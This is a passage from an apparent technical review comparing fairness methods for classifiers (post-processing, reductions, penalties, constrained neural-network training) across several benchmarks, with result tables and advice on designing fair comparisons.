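where t_a is the cut-off for group a. If the cut-offs are 0.40 and 0.55 and the applicant has a 70% chance of belonging to the second group, the personal cut-off is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.505. A reduction with a perfect base learner and no access to the group would arrive at a rule of the same form, because the learner would average the surcharges over the groups that an applicant might belong to.

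The quality of the group model limits how fair the result can be. Xian and Zhao prove that disparity exceeds the requested limit by at most a term that measures the model's error. The model need not identify anyone's group with certainty, as long as its probabilities are right on average in a sense called multicalibration. They report that LinearPost outperforms existing post-processing and in-processing methods when the fairness limit is strict. A lender barred from using race would still have to find out whether it may use an estimate of race.

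*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) compares post-processing decision rules based on an ordinary logistic regression with PF-SMG, an in-processing method that jointly minimises logistic loss and an approximate measure of disparity. The decision rules had a clearly better frontier on Adult. The paper attributes this to limitations of PF-SMG, not to the rules' explicit use of the protected attribute. PF-SMG is neither a reduction nor a method with a fixed penalty weight, so the result may not apply to those methods.

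### Output types, group definitions and biased labels

ABCFair covers ten methods, including exponentiated gradient, two penalties from the fairret library, and Cruz and Hardt's post-processing. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie ran them with neural networks on the five ACS data sets and on SchoolPerformance, which has data on 856 pupils, using five random seeds. They measured disparity as the largest relative deviation of any group's rate from the overall rate. If the overall approval rate is 40%, a disparity limit of 0.10 allows group rates from 36% to 44%.

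The benchmark defines groups in three ways. The binary format has two groups, the intersectional format treats every combination of attributes, such as black women, as a group, and the parallel format checks each attribute separately. Intersectional disparity is never lower than parallel disparity, because the rate for all women is an average of the rates for the subgroups of women.

Defrance and colleagues also evaluate both yes/no decisions and scores. For each method, they report the best performance it achieved within a given disparity limit. This is the accuracy of decisions on ACSPublicCoverage, with demographic parity and parallel groups:

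| Limit | Exponentiated gradient | fairret penalties | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 49.6% | limit not met | 77.5% |
| 0.30 | 72.3% | limit not met | 78.3% |
| 0.50 | 72.3% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

The methods ranked differently when their scores were compared by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. One of the fairret penalties kept the unconstrained network's 81.2% at every limit, while post-processing and exponentiated gradient had about 65–71%. This gap is largely due to the output format. A method that outputs only 0 or 1 has an AUROC equal to the average of its true positive and true negative rates, no matter how good the underlying scores were. For example, if these rates are 50% and 90%, the AUROC is 70%.

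The fairness constraint is unlikely to be the reason for exponentiated gradient's low accuracy in the table. The unconstrained network had 78.8% accuracy and a disparity of 0.50, so it already met the loosest limit. The reduction starts by training on unweighted records and should return a similar network when the limit is loose enough. The 6.5-point gap in accuracy more likely comes from the reduction's settings or from the code that connects it to the network.

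SchoolPerformance has two labels for each pupil, one from people's guesses about how the pupil would do and one from the actual outcome. Defrance and colleagues trained on the guesses, which they consider more biased. Lower disparity came with lower accuracy, as usual, when they also tested on the guesses, but with higher accuracy when they tested on the actual outcomes. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual outcomes.

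For example, suppose half of each group passes, but people guess 60% for one group and 40% for the other. Predicting equal pass rates for the two groups then moves the predictions away from the guesses and closer to the true rates. However, this evidence comes from one small data set. With 200 test records, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

### Constraints on neural networks

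Kliachkin and colleagues compared four algorithms that train a network under a fairness constraint against two baselines, ordinary training and training with a fairret penalty. They ran each method ten times on ACSIncome records of 17,917 people in Oklahoma, split into white and non-white, and did not give the network race as an input. Two of the algorithms are augmented Lagrangian methods, which raise a multiplier while the model violates its constraint, much as the λ-player does. Switching Subgradient reduces the prediction loss when the constraint holds and the violation when it doesn't. Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at each step to balance the two.

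The paper reports each group's average distance from the mean approval rate, which is half the gap when there are two groups. Doubling it gives these test results:

| Training | Gap in approval rates | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6 points | 20.9% |
| fairret penalty | 18.2 points | 21.1% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 11.6 points | 24.4% |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 16.6 points | 22.3% |
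| Stochastic Ghost | 17.2 points | 23.9% |
| Switching Subgradient | 20.6 points | 21.2% |

The constraint limited the difference in average loss between the groups, and the penalty targeted the difference in accuracy, so none of the methods targeted approval rates. Switching Subgradient satisfied its constraint best, but its gap in approval rates was no smaller than with ordinary training. The table therefore mainly shows that constraining losses is a poor way to equalise approval rates.

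In another experiment, on data from Virginia, the researchers constrained differences in loss for five groups defined by marital status. Penalizing these differences worked about as well as the constrained algorithms, although the penalty method eventually exceeded one limit on test data. It also needed preliminary runs to find a good penalty weight and was more sensitive to the choice of weight. The benchmark does not include any reduction methods.

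### Changing the trade-off after training

A bank may have to tighten its disparity limit after deploying a model. If the model was trained with a penalty or a reduction, the bank usually has to retrain it, whereas post-processing needs only new cut-offs. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) tried to keep this convenience while improving the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*.

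The starting point was FairBayes, a post-processing method for demographic parity with two groups. It approves people in the first group when their probability of a positive label exceeds ½ + t/(2p), and people in the second when it exceeds ½ − t/(2p), where p is that group's share of the population. The trade-off between accuracy and parity is controlled by t alone. If the first group makes up 25% of applicants and the second 75%, t = 0.05 gives cut-offs of 0.60 and 0.47.

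Loosening the limit brings both cut-offs back towards 0.5. This changes decisions only for people between the old and new cut-offs, and raises expected accuracy by |2q − 1| for a person with probability q. If the bank now approves someone with probability 0.58, the chance of a correct decision rises from 42% to 58%. The gain is largest for people close to the strictest cut-off, and a slight loosening is enough to change their decisions. Sakata and Fukuchi's method, GFB, therefore trains the network's features so that scores in this range cluster near that cut-off.

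They compared GFB with FairBayes and with YOTO, a single network that takes the desired trade-off as an input. They also included EPO and FairBiNN, two in-processing methods that need a new model for each setting. The measure was hypervolume, the area of the accuracy–disparity plane in which a method's results are at least as good on both counts. Larger is better, and the figures are averages over five runs:

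| Data set | EPO | FairBiNN | YOTO | FairBayes | GFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| UTKFace | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Adult | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| COMPAS | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Plain post-processing with FairBayes beat both in-processing methods on Adult but did worse than both on UTKFace, a set of face images. It also did worse on COMPAS, but the standard deviations there were as high as 0.08, so the ranking is uncertain. On a second measure, which penalises poor results at any setting, FairBayes beat both in-processing methods on all four data sets, and GFB did better still.

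GFB takes somewhat longer to train than FairBayes, handles only two groups and two labels, and does not yet cover equalized odds. It also uses the protected attribute when making predictions.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

The benchmarks overlap less than their titles suggest:

| Benchmark | Base learner | Reductions | Penalties | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | neural networks | no | yes | no |
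| Cruz and Hardt | four types | yes | no | yes |
| Defrance and colleagues | neural networks | yes | yes | yes |
| Kliachkin and colleagues | neural networks | no | yes | no |
| Sakata and Fukuchi | neural networks | no | no | yes |

A benchmark should use the same base learner for every method. Exponentiated gradient was among the best fairness methods when Cruz and Hardt ran it on boosted trees, but among the least accurate when Defrance and colleagues ran it on a neural network. The type of data also matters. Post-processing is hard to beat when the scores are nearly optimal, which is more plausible for boosted trees on a million census records than for a network trained on about 24,000 face images. That may be why post-processing won every comparison in Cruz and Hardt's study but not in Sakata and Fukuchi's.

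Each method also needs the same tuning effort. HSIC came first in FFB under one training configuration but lost its lead when Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues tried others. A fair test would try the same number of settings for every method, choose among them on validation data, and repeat the final training with enough random seeds to average out their effect.

The fairness measure and the type of output evaluated have to match what the methods were built to control. In ABCFair, post-processing was among the best methods for decisions but among the worst for scores. On SchoolPerformance, fairness seemed to reduce or improve accuracy depending on which test labels were used. A data set with hardly any initial disparity, such as ACSMobility with two groups, cannot distinguish good methods from bad ones.

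Finally, all methods should have the same access to the protected attribute at prediction time. Cruz and Hardt's conclusion holds for a bank that is allowed to set a different cut-off for each group, but a bank that isn't allowed to needs a comparison in which no method uses the attribute at prediction time.

None of these benchmarks includes the convex penalties of Berk and colleagues or the convex constraint of Donini and colleagues. One could compare them with the reductions by training logistic regression with each method on ACSIncome, with and without race as a feature, and measuring the gaps in decisions between groups at the same limits over many random splits.
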